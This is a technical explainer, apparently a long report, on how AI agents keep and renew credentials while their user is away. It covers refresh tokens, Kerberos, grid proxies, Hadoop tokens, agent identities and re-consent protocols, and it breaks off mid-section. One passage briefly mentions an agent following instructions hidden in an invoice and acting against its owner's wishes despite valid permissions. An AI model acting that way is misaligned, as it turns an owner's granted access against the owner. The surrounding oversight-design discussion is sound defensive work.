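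Google's seven-day limit could surprise a team that is still testing its agent. If the accountant authorized a prototype at noon on the Monday before the job, the refresh token would expire at noon on the following Monday, five hours before the work was due to finish. Google also allows each user only 100 refresh tokens per client, and issuing another cancels the oldest without warning. If the accountant authorized five workers separately for every job, 20 jobs would reach the limit, and the next job would cancel the oldest tokens, including any that a long-running agent still needed.

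Developers can sometimes avoid expiry. GitHub makes expiring user tokens optional, and a Slack access token never expires unless the developer turns on token rotation. According to a comparison by WorkOS, which sells login software, Box ends access after 60 days without a refresh, while Dropbox documents no expiry for refresh tokens.

None of the five applies an absolute expiry to ordinary server-side apps by default, though such limits are technically possible. Microsoft's *Configure tokens*, a guide to its login service for customer accounts, describes a refresh-token lifetime that extends with use and a separate limit after which the user must sign in again, however recent the latest refresh token is.

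### What the hourly exchange protects against

A refresh token still has advantages over a 90-day access token. The invoice agent sends its access token to the accounting system with every request, perhaps thousands of times over the weekend, and each request passes through software that might log the token. The agent sends its refresh token only to the authorization server, about 71 times.

A stolen refresh token may also be useless without a second secret. The OpenID Foundation requires a client to authenticate with its registered method when it refreshes, and Slack requires the app's ID and secret. This works well for an agent on a company's own server, as long as the secret is not stored beside the token. It works less well for a program on the user's computer because, as Google notes, developers embed the client secret in the source code, where it "is obviously not treated as a secret".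 Such programs therefore need key binding or rotation.

Microsoft's version of rotation returns a new refresh token at each use but does not revoke the old one. Parallel workers therefore cannot lock one another out, but a thief can keep refreshing alongside the real agent without triggering an alert.

The most important advantage is that the authorization server can refuse to issue the next access token. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* relies on this. The ministry will not extend access tokens beyond the default of one hour, because if someone stole an eight-hour token, it could not end their access until the token expired. It tells developers to use refresh tokens instead. In the invoice job, hourly refreshing gives the server 71 opportunities to stop the agent, compared with none for a 72-hour access token that the accounting system accepts without checking with the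 server.

### What the server checks at renewal

These opportunities are valuable only if the server checks something that may have changed since the last exchange. The OpenID Foundation requires the server to check that the refresh token is valid, that it belongs to the client presenting it, and that the client authenticates successfully. A server that made only these checks would renew the invoice agent's access even if the accountant had left the company or the agent had finished its work, unless someone had revoked the token.

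Real servers do connect refresh tokens to events in the user's account. Microsoft lists which events revoke them. For an agent that runs on a server and can keep a secret, the list has these results:

| Event during the weekend | Does the refresh token still work? |
|---|---|
| The accountant's password expires | Yes |
| The accountant changes the password | Yes |
| The accountant uses single sign-out | Yes |
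| An administrator resets the password in the Azure portal | Yes |
| An administrator resets the password in the Entra admin center | No |
| The accountant or an administrator revokes the refresh tokens | No |

This is convenient for unattended work, since a password that expires on Saturday does not interrupt the job. It could also mislead an administrator who resets the accountant's password in the Azure portal because the company suspects a break-in. The agent keeps its access, and so does anyone who has copied its refresh token and secret. The administrator has to revoke the refresh tokens as well.

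Google offers a stricter control that lets companies using its cloud platform require users to re-authenticate after 1 to 24 hours. When the period ends, the server rejects the refresh token of any app with the cloud platform scope, as if the token had been revoked. An agent that started at 17:00 on Friday under a 24-hour limit would have to stop by 17:00 on Saturday. Google therefore warns developers not to use a person's credentials for long-running jobs on a server. Microsoft also lets companies set how often users must sign in, and its *Configure token lifetime policies* recommends using a separate policy to do so.

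Google's control shows that renewal can be a real barrier, but it measures the time since a person last logged in. It would stop an agent on Saturday afternoon even if the agent was working correctly, and it would let a faulty one continue until then.

Parecki's draft also allows servers to refuse any refresh because of current policy, signs of risk or "any other factor", and to narrow or revoke the refresh token's scope at any time. If, on Saturday morning, the company withdrew the accountant's right to post journal entries, a server that re-read the company's rules could drop that scope at the next refresh. However, the draft doesn't require such checks. The provider documents above describe checks on tokens, clients and user accounts, but not on whether the agent's task is still running or how the agent has behaved.

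So it is fair to compare refresh tokens to long-lived credentials in many current systems. Refreshing lets a company cut off access quickly once someone notices a problem, but it does little to detect the problem. If nobody intervenes, an active agent keeps its access.

### An end date that refreshing cannot move

An absolute expiry limits access even if nobody is monitoring it. Watson's draft has two fields: `refresh_token_timeout`, the idle timeout in seconds, and `authorization_expires_in`, the number of seconds until the user's permission expires.

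In Watson's example of a seven-day idle timeout and a ten-day authorization, the server would return these values. The day 9 row extends the example.

| Day of the exchange | `refresh_token_timeout` | `authorization_expires_in` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 604,800 (7 days) | 864,000 (10 days) |
| 2 | 604,800 (7 days) | 691,200 (8 days) |
| 7 | 259,200 (3 days) | 259,200 (3 days) |
| 9 | 86,400 (1 day) | 86,400 (1 day) |

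From day 3, the refresh token expires when the authorization ends, and further exchanges cannot extend the token's life. If the authorization had no end date, the server would return a lifetime of 604,800 seconds (one week) at every exchange, and a client that refreshed once a week could continue for years.

A server may return only one of the fields. If it returns only the idle timeout, the authorization is indefinite. If it returns only the time left on the authorization, access ends at a fixed time, and the client can leave the refresh token unused until then. Under these rules, Microsoft's usual arrangement would appear as an idle timeout of 7,776,000 seconds (90 days) with no authorization limit, so a company could see that an active agent's access had no end date.

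But Watson's draft does not require servers to set an end date. They only have to report one if it exists, and they may instead return a very large number, such as 315,569,520 seconds (ten years). The draft would make endless access easier to recognise but would not prevent it.

Watson insists that neither kind of token may outlast the authorization. A server could in theory issue a refresh token that expires later than the authorization and check both expiry dates at every exchange. Watson considers this a dangerous source of bugs, because a server that failed to check the authorization's expiry date would give the client access after the user's permission had ended.

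The user can still move the end date by renewing the permission. Watson suggests a page where users can extend an authorization. The server would then update the existing refresh token, and the client would receive the new date at its next exchange. The accountant could use this page to give the invoice agent another day, but the agent could not extend its own access.

A single expiry time may not be enough if permissions end at different times. Suppose the accountant allows the agent to read invoices for 30 days but to post journal entries for only four. Watson recommends that the server report the shorter time, four days. The agent might then ask the accountant to renew both permissions, although one has weeks left. The agent could instead hold a separate refresh token for each permission. Watson mentions this option for separating financial data from basic user information, and notes that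 it makes the tokens harder to manage and requires more approvals from the user.

This conflicts with Parecki's approach, which puts all the permissions in one refresh token so the user approves only once. For the invoice job, separate tokens seem better if the agent will keep reading the accounts after the quarter is closed. Otherwise, one refresh token that expires soon after the job is simpler.

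Suppose the company sets a 24-hour idle timeout and an 80-hour authorization, ending at 01:00 on Tuesday. At 17:00 on Friday, the server reports 86,400 seconds for the idle timeout and 288,000 for the authorization. When the accountant returns at 09:00 on Monday, both values are 57,600 seconds (16 hours). The agent has eight hours of work left, so it can finish with eight hours to spare.

### What a thief could gain from the invoice job

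The authorization's end date strongly affects how long a stolen refresh token works. If a job lasts *T* and the authorization lasts *E*, both counted from the start of the job, a thief who copies the token at a random moment during the job can use it for *E* − *T*/2 on average. With a 90-day authorization and a three-day job, that is 88.5 days, about 4,250 times the 30-minute average for a one-hour access token.

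| What the thief copies during the job | Average time left | Longest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour access token | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Refresh token, 80-hour authorization | 44 hours | 80 hours |
| Refresh token, 7-day authorization | 5.5 days | 7 days |
| Refresh token, 90-day authorization | 88.5 days | 90 days |
| Refresh token, 90-day idle timeout only | No limit if the thief keeps refreshing | No limit |

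These figures describe the worst case, in which the thief can use the refresh token without a key or has stolen the key too, the server does not invalidate old refresh tokens, and nobody notices the theft. They do not measure how likely a theft is. An agent sends its refresh token to far fewer places than its access token, so a thief may have fewer chances to copy the refresh token.

A 90-day authorization also lasts 87 days longer than the 72-hour task. The agent no longer needs access during that time, but someone could still find the refresh token in a forgotten file or backup. If a theft were equally likely at any moment of the 90 days, the chance of it happening after the task ended would be 29 in 30.

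Rotation helps least in those 87 days. While the agent is working, its next refresh either reveals the theft or disables the stolen copy, usually within an hour. But the agent makes its last exchange at about 16:00 on Monday. Anyone who copies the refresh token after that is the only one using it, so the server never receives the same token twice and does not detect the theft.

The agent should therefore revoke its refresh token as the last step of the job, which also disables any copies. That step might not run if the agent crashes or someone stops it early. With the 80-hour authorization, any remaining access would still end at 01:00 on Tuesday, eight hours after the job was due to finish.

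## How can a job keep its access after its user has logged off?

Computers ran jobs for absent users long before AI agents existed. Universities and research centres queued calculations that could start at night and run for days, which raised much the same problem as the invoice job. Several of their login systems came to use frequent credential renewal up to a fixed final limit, like that of the 80-hour authorization. When a job needed longer than the limit allowed, people often went back to permanent passwords and keys.

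### Kerberos tickets with two end times

Windows networks still use Kerberos, a login system from MIT's Project Athena. A user logs in with a password and gets a ticket from a server called the key distribution center. The user's software can use this ticket to get others for particular services, such as a file store.

Neuman (2005), in *Kerberos V5*, points out that a ticket that lasted for the whole job would be useful to a thief for just as long. Short tickets would limit the damage, but the job would need lasting access to the user's secret key to log in again for each one, which Neuman calls "an even greater risk".

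Renewable tickets avoid both problems. Each one has an end time, usually hours away, and a later renew-until limit. Before the end time, the job presents the ticket and receives a new one. Under the rule in Neuman's (1989) *Proposal for long-lived revocable tickets*, the new ticket lasts for the old ticket's lifetime or the lifetime the job requests, whichever is shorter, but never past the renew-until limit. The server copies that limit unchanged into every new ticket, so the job cannot extend it by renewing.

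Microsoft's *Kerberos Policy* sets a default ticket lifetime of 10 hours and a default renewal limit of seven days. A ticket that the invoice job received at 17:00 on Friday would last until 03:00 on Saturday, and the job would need seven renewals to reach 17:00 on Monday. If it kept renewing every 10 hours, the renewal at hour 160 would add only eight hours because of the seven-day limit. The job would lose access for good at 17:00 the following Friday, four days after it had finished its work.

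A job that misses a renewal can't recover by itself, because the server will not renew an expired ticket. A fault that froze the invoice job for 11 hours would end its access.

The server can also refuse any renewal. An administrator who learns of a theft can put the time of the original login on a "hot list", and the server then refuses to renew any ticket that descends from that login. The thief can use the current ticket only until it expires. The standard makes this check optional. By default, Microsoft's server also checks each request for a service ticket against the user's current account rights. Administrators can turn off this second check because it can slow down access to services.

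Kerberos can also issue a postdated ticket for a job that is still waiting in a queue. The ticket is invalid when the user receives it, and the job has to ask the server to activate it once the start time has passed. If someone steals the ticket from the queue and the user reports the theft, the server refuses to activate it.

In 2007, Jason Edgecombe asked on a mailing list for a script that would take a user's password and keep logging in throughout a 15-day job. In *Renewing tokens for long-running jobs*, Allbery (2007) advised against keeping the password in a running program and suggested raising the renewal limit to 15 days without changing the ordinary ticket lifetime. If the organization then disabled the user's account, the server would reject the next renewal, and the job would lose access when its current ticket ran out.

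### MyProxy and the grid

Research computing grids, which let scientists run jobs on machines at many institutions, used certificates instead of tickets. Users signed a proxy certificate for each job with their own long-lasting certificate and private key. The proxy had its own key and lasted 12 hours by default, according to ManKier's *grid-proxy-init*. The job could act for the user without holding the user's permanent key.

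A job that ran for more than 12 hours needed new proxies. MyProxy, a server that stores credentials, supplied them in four steps:

1. The user uploads a credential to MyProxy and names the service that may renew it, such as a job scheduler. The stored credential lasts a week by default.
2. The job starts with a 12-hour proxy.
3. Before the proxy expires, the scheduler asks MyProxy for another. It has to prove its own identity and also present an existing credential for the same user.
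4. MyProxy issues a new proxy. The scheduler can repeat this until the stored credential expires or someone removes it.

Because step 3 requires a second proof, a thief who has the scheduler's own key still cannot get a user's credentials from MyProxy without a working credential for that user. MyProxy can also run without the named-service rule and let any holder of a user's valid proxy renew it, but its manual advises against this because a thief could then keep renewing a stolen proxy until the stored credential expired.

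*A credential renewal service for long-running jobs* (Kouril and Basney, 2005) explains that nobody could reliably set a grid job's credential lifetime in advance to match its running time, which depended on how the program performed and how busy the machines were. The same applies to an AI agent. If the invoices were messier than usual and the job took 100 hours, even the 80-hour authorization would be too short.

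Basney (2005), in *Managing Credentials with MyProxy*, adds that a renewal service gives administrators a single place to monitor and stop jobs. They can turn off renewal when a job completes or when they suspect a break-in. Users can also stop renewal for running jobs by deleting the stored proxy, according to Nikhef's *Using the Grid/Long lived jobs*, a Dutch guide for grid users. A job would still have its current proxy for up to 12 hours.

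Grid operators relied on this control. EGEE's *Proxy lifetime limits* (2007), a security notice for a large European grid, records an agreement to limit proxies to 24 hours so that security teams could quickly cut off a malicious user. Longer jobs had to use renewal. The arrangement's weakness is that it stores many users' private keys in one database, which Basney acknowledges is a target for attack.

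### Hadoop tokens and the seven-day limit

Hadoop is software that stores and processes data across many machines. Its users log in with Kerberos, but a job may wait in a queue until after its user has logged off. Cloudera's *Kerberos Concepts* explains that Hadoop therefore gives the job a delegation token, a credential that lets it act as the user.

For Hadoop's file system, Apache's *Delegation tokens* gives a default renewal interval of 24 hours, after which an unrenewed token stops working, and a maximum lifetime of seven days, after which no one can renew it. Hadoop's scheduler, YARN, traditionally renewed the token while the job ran, and Cloudera notes that the system cancels it when the job is complete. The invoice job would fit within these limits and would lose access when it finished, instead of keeping it for four spare days.

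Jobs that never finish, such as those that process a continuous stream of data, outlast the seven-day maximum lifetime of a delegation token. Dhoot, in *Support arbitrary max expiration times for delegation token*, describes this maximum as a problem for long-running applications and asks that users be able to choose a limit for their own tokens. The request is still open, but an operator can change the limit for everyone. Huawei Cloud's *Configuring the Maximum Lifetime of an HDFS Token* documents a setting that accepts values up to 10 trillion milliseconds, or about 317 years.

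### How permanent keys came back

Many teams got around the limit with a keytab, a file of long-term Kerberos keys that lets a program log in without a password prompt. Cloudera's *Configuring authentication for long-running Spark Streaming jobs* tells users to supply a keytab when they submit the job. Hadoop copies the file to the machine that manages the job, and that machine periodically logs in again and gets new delegation tokens.

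The seven-day maximum then has little effect, because every login starts a new seven days. The keytab works until someone changes the account's key, which may not happen for years. It also gives more access than the token it replaces. Cloudera points out that a stolen keytab would give access to every service the user can reach. Neuman wanted renewable tickets to avoid this risk, but the keytab is now stored on a machine in the cluster.

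Restarts were another reason to use keytabs. YARN restarts a failed application with the tokens from its original submission, even if the application has since obtained newer ones. Apache Hadoop's *YARN Application Security* warns that an application that restarts after those tokens expire needs either a keytab or a new token from a client. A long-running AI agent could fail the same way if the software that restarts it saved only Friday evening's credentials.

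Some administrators gave the job its own account. In the mailing list thread *Kerberos ticket maximum renewable lifetime*, a user of Samba, which provides Windows-style file sharing and login, wanted tickets to last longer. Rowland, a contributor, suggested creating an account just for the program, with a script that logs in again when the ticket expires. The script would still need a keytab file, but a thief who copied it would get only the program's permissions instead of a person's.

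Even a job with a keytab could fail if it had to restart after seven days. *YARN Security*, a guide for the Apache Samza stream-processing software, lists a keytab among the settings a job needs on a secure cluster. To allow restarts after seven days, it also tells operators to let the cluster's resource manager create new delegation tokens for the user. The resource manager has to be trustworthy, since it can then act for users who have logged off.

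### AWS background sessions

Amazon's cloud business has built a version of this for jobs that analyse data. AWS (2025) introduced user background sessions in SageMaker Studio, its workspace for machine learning, in August 2025. They work as follows:

1. An administrator turns on trusted identity propagation, which passes the user's identity to each AWS service that the job uses.
2. The user signs in and starts a job by hand.
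3. IAM Identity Center, AWS's login service for an organization's staff, creates a background session separate from the user's ordinary login.
4. The job reads data with the user's own permissions and group memberships. The user can sign out or turn off the computer.
5. The session ends when the job completes or reaches the session's time limit, whichever comes first.

An ordinary login lasts eight hours by default, according to AWS's *User interactive sessions*, so one that began at 17:00 on Friday would end at 01:00 on Saturday. Background sessions last seven days by default, according to AWS's *User background sessions*, and administrators can set any duration from 15 minutes to 90 days.

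Step 5 is the most useful part for security. A company might allow 90 days because one team trains very large models, but a 72-hour job would still lose its session when it finished. A job that hung and never reported completion would keep its session for the full 90 days. Some services may also have shorter limits. In EMR Serverless, which runs large data jobs, one kind of interactive session stops after 24 hours even if the background session has days left.

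Shortening the limit or turning off background sessions affects only new sessions. To stop a suspicious job that is already running, an administrator has to end the user's active sessions directly. Ending them is also wise whenever an employee leaves.

Background sessions do not work for automated, scheduled workflows, because a user has to start each job by hand. AWS also does not let a customer's own application create them. The accountant could use a background session to analyse exported invoices inside SageMaker Studio, but a custom agent that posts entries to an outside accounting system needs another way to keep its access.

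### Microsoft's long-running on-behalf-of flow

Developers can build Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow into their own services. The flow lets a service exchange a user's access token for another token that works with a second service. The new token carries the user's delegated permissions and never the application's own, so users cannot gain extra access by going through a more powerful program.

The original access token might last only an hour, so a long job needs an additional step. Microsoft's *On-behalf-of flows with MSAL.NET* describes the procedure, which for the invoice job would go like this:

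1. At 17:00 on Friday, the accountant's browser sends an access token to the company's agent service.
2. Before the job starts, the service sends this token to Microsoft Entra, the company's authorization server. It receives an access token for the accounting system and a refresh token.
3. The service stores both under a session key, which is a label for finding them again. Microsoft's *Call downstream APIs from web APIs* suggests using the job's own identifier.
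4. When the agent needs access, the service looks up the session key. If the access token has expired, Microsoft's software uses the refresh token to get another.
5. When the job is done, the service makes a "stop" call that deletes the stored tokens.

The service should make the first exchange, in step 2, before it puts the job in the queue. If it queued the job at 17:00 and waited until 18:30 to make the exchange, the accountant's one-hour token would already have expired and the exchange would fail.

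A service that keeps the tokens only in memory loses them when it restarts, and it cannot replace them because it no longer has a valid token from the accountant. Microsoft recommends a shared cache that survives restarts. It also recommends deleting entries after a period without use, since its software suggests no expiry date for them. That period has to be longer than the longest time the job goes without using a token. If the cache deleted entries after two hours without use, and the agent spent three hours on one supplier's invoices without needing a token, it would have none when it next needed one.

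Entra can also require a new login at any time. The job then gets an error, and the service has to wait for the accountant to sign in. Revoking consent can end the job's access too. If neither happens, the job can continue for as long as the refresh token works. The stop call is the only step linked to the end of the task, and a crash can prevent it. The call deletes only the service's copy of the refresh token, so the company should revoke the token if it suspects that someone else has a copy.

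### A stored token, an agent identity or tokens on demand

These systems suggest three designs for an AI agent. One is a stored user token, as in Microsoft's flow. The agent's service keeps a refresh token and uses it to act as the accountant. The agent has no more access than the accountant does, and the accounting system can apply the accountant's permissions as usual. However, the service has to protect a refresh token for every user.

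Another option is to give the agent its own workload identity, an identity that belongs to a running program. The agent gets access by proving where it runs:

1. The platform that starts the agent, such as a cloud service, records which program it has started and on which machine.
2. The platform gives the agent a signed statement of its identity that expires soon, perhaps within an hour.
3. The agent presents the statement to the authorization server, which checks the platform's signature and issues an access token to the agent.
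4. Before the statement expires, the platform checks that it is still running the same program and issues a new one.

This solves the restart problem that Hadoop users had. If the agent crashes on Sunday and restarts on another machine, that machine can attest to the agent's identity, so the agent doesn't need a token saved on Friday. The journal entries also appear under the agent's name, so an auditor can tell them apart from the accountant's own.

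The agent needs its own permissions, however, and these can easily be too broad. *Build daemon applications and agent identities with Microsoft.Identity.Web*, a guide for developers of background programs, includes an example that retrieves a list of the organization's users. If an invoice agent could read every department's accounts, a junior employee might ask it for records they have no right to see. The agent's service would have to check each request against the requester's permissions.

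Proof of location is also weak evidence that the agent should continue. An agent can be running on the right machine when it has finished its work and gone idle, or when it is following instructions hidden in an invoice. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) argues that an agent can have a valid identity and stay within its permissions while acting against its owner's wishes.

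In the remaining design, a trusted service keeps the users' refresh tokens and gives the agent a short-lived user token when it needs one. Auth0's *Token Vault Privileged Worker* describes a product of this kind in early access. The agent uses its private key to sign a request that identifies the agent, the user and the outside account to be accessed. Auth0 checks the request and returns a short-lived access token. The user doesn't need a session, and the refresh token never leaves Auth0.

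Auth0 limits each agent credential to five connections to outside accounts and 20 scopes. It rejects repeated requests, can restrict the agent to known network addresses, and requires the agent to state a business purpose for the log. According to Auth0, these measures keep the damage from a leaked credential small. That seems plausible for the kinds of data a thief could reach, but none of the measures limits how many users' data would be exposed. A credential that covered only the accounting system might still work for every accountant who had connected to it. The stated purpose helps an investigator but does little to stop an attacker, who can write a convincing one.

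MyProxy was stricter in that its renewing service had to present an existing credential for the user, whereas Auth0's agent only has to name the user. Auth0's approach is more convenient for an agent that resumes after a week with no valid token, because under MyProxy's rule the user would have to authenticate again.

The designs also put control in different places:

| Design | Who can end access | What happens if the accountant leaves the company | Permanent secret that remains |
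|---|---|---|---|
| Stored user token | The accountant or an administrator, by revoking the refresh token | The agent keeps access until someone revokes the token or blocks the account | The service's own secret or key, stored along with long-lasting refresh tokens |
| Agent's own identity | An administrator, by removing the agent's permissions or stopping the program | The agent keeps working | None in the agent, but the platform has a signing key |
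| User tokens on demand | An administrator, by disabling the agent's key, or anyone able to remove the user's stored connection | The agent can keep getting tokens until someone removes the connection or blocks the account | The agent's private key, and the refresh tokens in the trusted service |

Suppose the company dismisses the accountant at 10:00 on Saturday and immediately blocks their account. An agent with a stored user token would fail at its next refresh, within an hour, and could leave a correction half-finished. An agent with its own identity would complete the reconciliation, but there might be nobody left to check the results, so the company would have to appoint a new owner.

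For the invoice job, the agent's own identity seems better, because the accounts belong to the company and have to be reconciled no matter who works there. An agent that sorts one person's email should usually lose access when that person leaves, so a user token suits it better. If many agents need user tokens, a trusted service is easier to monitor than a separate store of refresh tokens for each agent. But a break-in at that service could expose far more people, as Basney recognized with MyProxy.

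### Standing delegation for repeated runs

Many agents repeat the same job. The accountant's company closes its books every quarter, so the agent needs access for one weekend every three months. A refresh token that lasted all year would cover every run, but it would also work during the months in between.

Kaul and colleagues propose a standing delegation, a long-lasting permission that authorizes short-lived credentials for each separate run. It is part of AgentBound, their design for a service that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The standing delegation names the agent and sets its widest permitted scope, how often it runs and an absolute expiry. The owner, here the accountant, signs it. The agent cannot use this document to open the accounting system. Each run goes through these steps:

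1. When a run is due, AgentBound checks the standing delegation.
2. It fetches the latest version of the owner's "constitution", a signed set of rules for the agent's conduct. One rule might require approval for any journal entry above €10,000.
3. It creates a task delegation for this run, with its own identifier, a scope no wider than the standing delegation's, and a short lifetime. The task delegation also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the current rules.
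4. The agent works under the task delegation until it expires. The next run needs a new one.

The accountant can therefore change the rules in May and have them apply to the July run without authorizing the agent again. AgentBound also checks each action against the delegation, the constitution and a description of what the action does in the target system. It applies the strictest result, so a broad permission cannot override a rule that requires approval.

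With an 80-hour task delegation each quarter, the agent would have usable credentials for 320 hours a year, or less than 4% of the time. But 80 hours is still a long time, and AgentBound fetches the rules only before a run begins. If the accountant tightened a rule on Saturday morning, the agent would not get the new version until the next quarter.

Splitting the weekend into 24 three-hour runs would apply a changed rule within three hours, but it would complicate the schedule. A year-long standing delegation with a three-hour interval would permit 2,920 runs, though the four weekends need only 96. The accountant could instead sign a new standing delegation for each weekend, with an absolute expiry after 80 hours. That would be close to a mission, but the accountant would have to approve each quarter's job.

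The owner can revoke a standing delegation to prevent further runs. An administrator would need that power too, because nothing in the delegation's listed contents depends on the owner still working for the company. Otherwise, a departed accountant's signature could keep authorizing runs until the expiry date. The owner, the agent and AgentBound also each have a permanent signing key. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has stolen the owner's or AgentBound's key, and that the agent can reach the accounting system only through AgentBound.

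Kaul and colleagues have designed a test of AgentBound but have not published results. Each test case combines a proposed action with a delegation, a set of rules and a description of the target system, and sets the correct decision in advance. The test measures how often AgentBound decides correctly, how many forbidden actions get through, how reliably an outsider can verify its records and how much delay it adds. It also compares the full system with three reduced versions, including one that checks only the delegation. None of the five categories of test case is specifically about standing delegation, so good scores would be only weak evidence that revoking a standing delegation stops the next run.

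## How can an agent get a new login or consent while its user is away?

Stored tokens and standing delegations cover only what the accountant agreed to before logging off. If the accounting system requires a new login or consent during the weekend, the agent has to reach someone who may be asleep. Several protocols can carry this request, but they differ in what they require from the person.

### A new login, a wider permission or one approval

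| What the person does | What triggers the request | Example in the invoice job | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-authenticates | A service finds the last login too old or too weak | The accounting system accepts entries only within 12 hours of a login | The recorded time and type of login |
| Re-consents | The permission is about to end, or the agent needs one it lacks | The job overruns and needs another day | The authorization |
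| Approves one action | A particular operation needs its own approval | A journal entry exceeds €10,000 | That entry only |

An agent that confuses a login request with an approval request can waste its only chance to reach the accountant that night. If the accounting system requires approval for an €18,400 entry and the agent asks for a login instead, the entry will still fail even if the accountant wakes up and logs in correctly, and by then the accountant may have gone back to bed.

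Exchanging a refresh token doesn't help in any of these cases. An old login, a missing approval and an expired access token all normally produce a 401 error, so a worker that answers every 401 by refreshing would retry and fail again in the first two cases. The software around the model therefore has to read the name of the error. `insufficient_user_authentication` means the user needs to log in again, and `transaction_authorization_required` means an approval is needed.

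### Sending the request to the user's phone

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a client ask for a login without opening a browser. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out the final version 1.0. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends a request directly to the authorization server and proves its own identity. The request lists the scopes and includes exactly one hint about who the user is, such as the accountant's email address or an ID token (a signed record of an earlier login).
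2. The server replies at once with an identifier for the request and the number of seconds the request will stay valid.
3. The server contacts the accountant's phone. The accountant logs in there and accepts or refuses the request.
4. If the accountant accepts, the agent receives an access token and possibly a refresh token.

Step 3 includes both a login and a decision about access, so CIBA can handle re-authentication and re-consent.

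The developer chooses in advance how the agent gets the result. In poll mode, the agent repeatedly queries the server, which returns `authorization_pending` until the accountant decides. In ping mode, the server notifies the agent, which then collects the tokens. In push mode, the server sends the tokens directly, so the company has to secure the address that receives them.

Ping mode works best when the user is asleep. Polling at the default five-second interval would take 4,320 requests over a six-hour wait, though the server can reduce this to about 720 by holding each request open for 30 seconds. In ping mode, the server doesn't have to send a ping when a request expires, so the agent needs its own timer.

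CIBA was designed for users who are awake and expecting the request, rather than users who are away. Its examples are a caller to a call centre, a customer at a bank counter and a shopper at a till. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a version of CIBA for financial services, adds a driver at a fuel station.

A newer OpenID proposal, *openid-deferred-token-response* (2026), allows a login to take any amount of time, but the user has to start it. It could suit a slow identity check that the accountant starts on Friday, but not a login that the agent first needs overnight.

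### When the last login is too old

A service can also demand a more recent or stronger login. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define the messages for this. Their document, RFC 9470, is a published internet standard. It involves these steps:

1. The agent tries to post a journal entry with a working access token.
2. The accounting system returns a 401 error that states its requirements. `max_age` is the longest time allowed since the last login, in seconds, and `acr_values` lists the types of login it accepts.
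3. The agent sends the accountant's browser to the authorization server with the same requirements.
4. The accountant logs in, and the server issues a new access token that records when and how.
5. The agent repeats its original request with the new token.

The recorded login time does not change when the agent refreshes its token. If the accounting system set `max_age` to 43,200 seconds (12 hours) and the accountant logged in at 17:00 on Friday, the system would reject every entry from 05:00 on Saturday until the accountant returned 52 hours later. For Friday's login to cover the whole job, the limit would have to be at least 72 hours. Bertocci and Campbell acknowledge that a company can set requirements its users cannot meet.

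Step 3 requires the accountant to be at a browser. A CIBA request can also carry `acr_values`, so a company could try to meet the requirement through the accountant's phone instead. Bertocci and Campbell describe only the browser route, so a developer would have to check that the company's authorization server supports using CIBA this way.

The agent should keep its older access token in the meantime. If the accounting system requires a recent login only for posting, the agent can still use that token to read invoices.

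### When a tool server needs permission

Standards provide less support for re-consent. *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to ask for missing details of the user's delegation rather than a new login. It is an unnumbered working copy of an Internet-Draft, dated June 2025.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers one common case, in which a separate company runs the MCP server that connects the agent to the accounting system. The agent needs permission to use the MCP server, and the MCP server needs the accountant's permission to use the accounting system. If the accountant's permission expires, the MCP server can ask for it again through URL-mode elicitation, which sends the user to a web page. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision, forbids using this method to authorize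 the agent's own access to the MCP server.

1. The agent asks the MCP server to post an entry.
2. The MCP server ends the call with a message that it needs input. The message contains a link and usually a `requestState`, a block of data that only the server can interpret.
3. The program running the agent shows the accountant the full link and asks whether to open it.
4. The accountant opens the link. The MCP server confirms that this is the same user and passes the browser to the accounting system's authorization server, where the accountant logs in and consents.
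5. The MCP server stores the new tokens and never passes them to the agent.
6. The agent's program repeats the original call and returns the `requestState` unchanged.

The program sends the reply "accept" when the accountant agrees to open the link, which may be before they have logged in, so "accept" does not mean the agent has permission. The agent finds out whether the login succeeded when it repeats the call and gets either a result or another request for input, because the server does not report this directly.

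The `requestState` can expire during a long wait. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that servers give it a short expiry and tie it to the user and the original call. If the accountant answers after five hours, the server may reject the `requestState`, and the agent would then have to start the call over.

*Tasks*, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol, handles long waits better. The server gives the agent a lasting task ID and marks the task `input_required` when it needs input from a person. The agent can save the ID, restart and check the same task later. Each request for input has its own key, which the server never reuses within that task, so the agent can avoid showing the accountant the same question twice. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, requests for input in the previous design still blocked the program, which defeated the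 purpose of using tasks.

None of this alerts the accountant. MCP delivers the request to the program running the agent, and if nobody is watching that program, nobody sees the link. The company has to add its own alert. The first version of *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an Internet-Draft by Hardt, lets the server contact the user by email, push notification or messaging. The draft had reached revision 05 by June 2026.

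### When another agent needs permission

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents from different developers. Suppose the invoice agent asks a specialist tax agent to check one supplier, and the tax agent lacks permission to read the records. The tax agent can move the task to the state called `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` in version 1.0 of the protocol, with a message explaining what it needs. The request then passes back along the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide.

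In an early version of A2A, the client obtained the new credentials outside the protocol and sent them in a later message. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, written for version 0.3.0, implements this by looking for a second access token inside each message. If there is none, it replies with an auth-required challenge that includes where to get one. The reply has HTTP code 200, so an agent that checked only the code would miss the challenge. Any intermediate agent that logs whole messages could record the token. MCP avoids this by keeping such credentials away from the agent's program.

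The auth-required state only gives an agent a standard way to pause. A2A deliberately does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents. The invoice agent would still need an authorization server to turn the accountant's answer into a limited credential.

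### Approval for a single journal entry

A fresh login proves that the accountant was present, but not that they agreed to a particular journal entry. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get that agreement. It is an Internet-Draft at revision 00, dated June 2026, and expires on 27 December 2026 unless updated.

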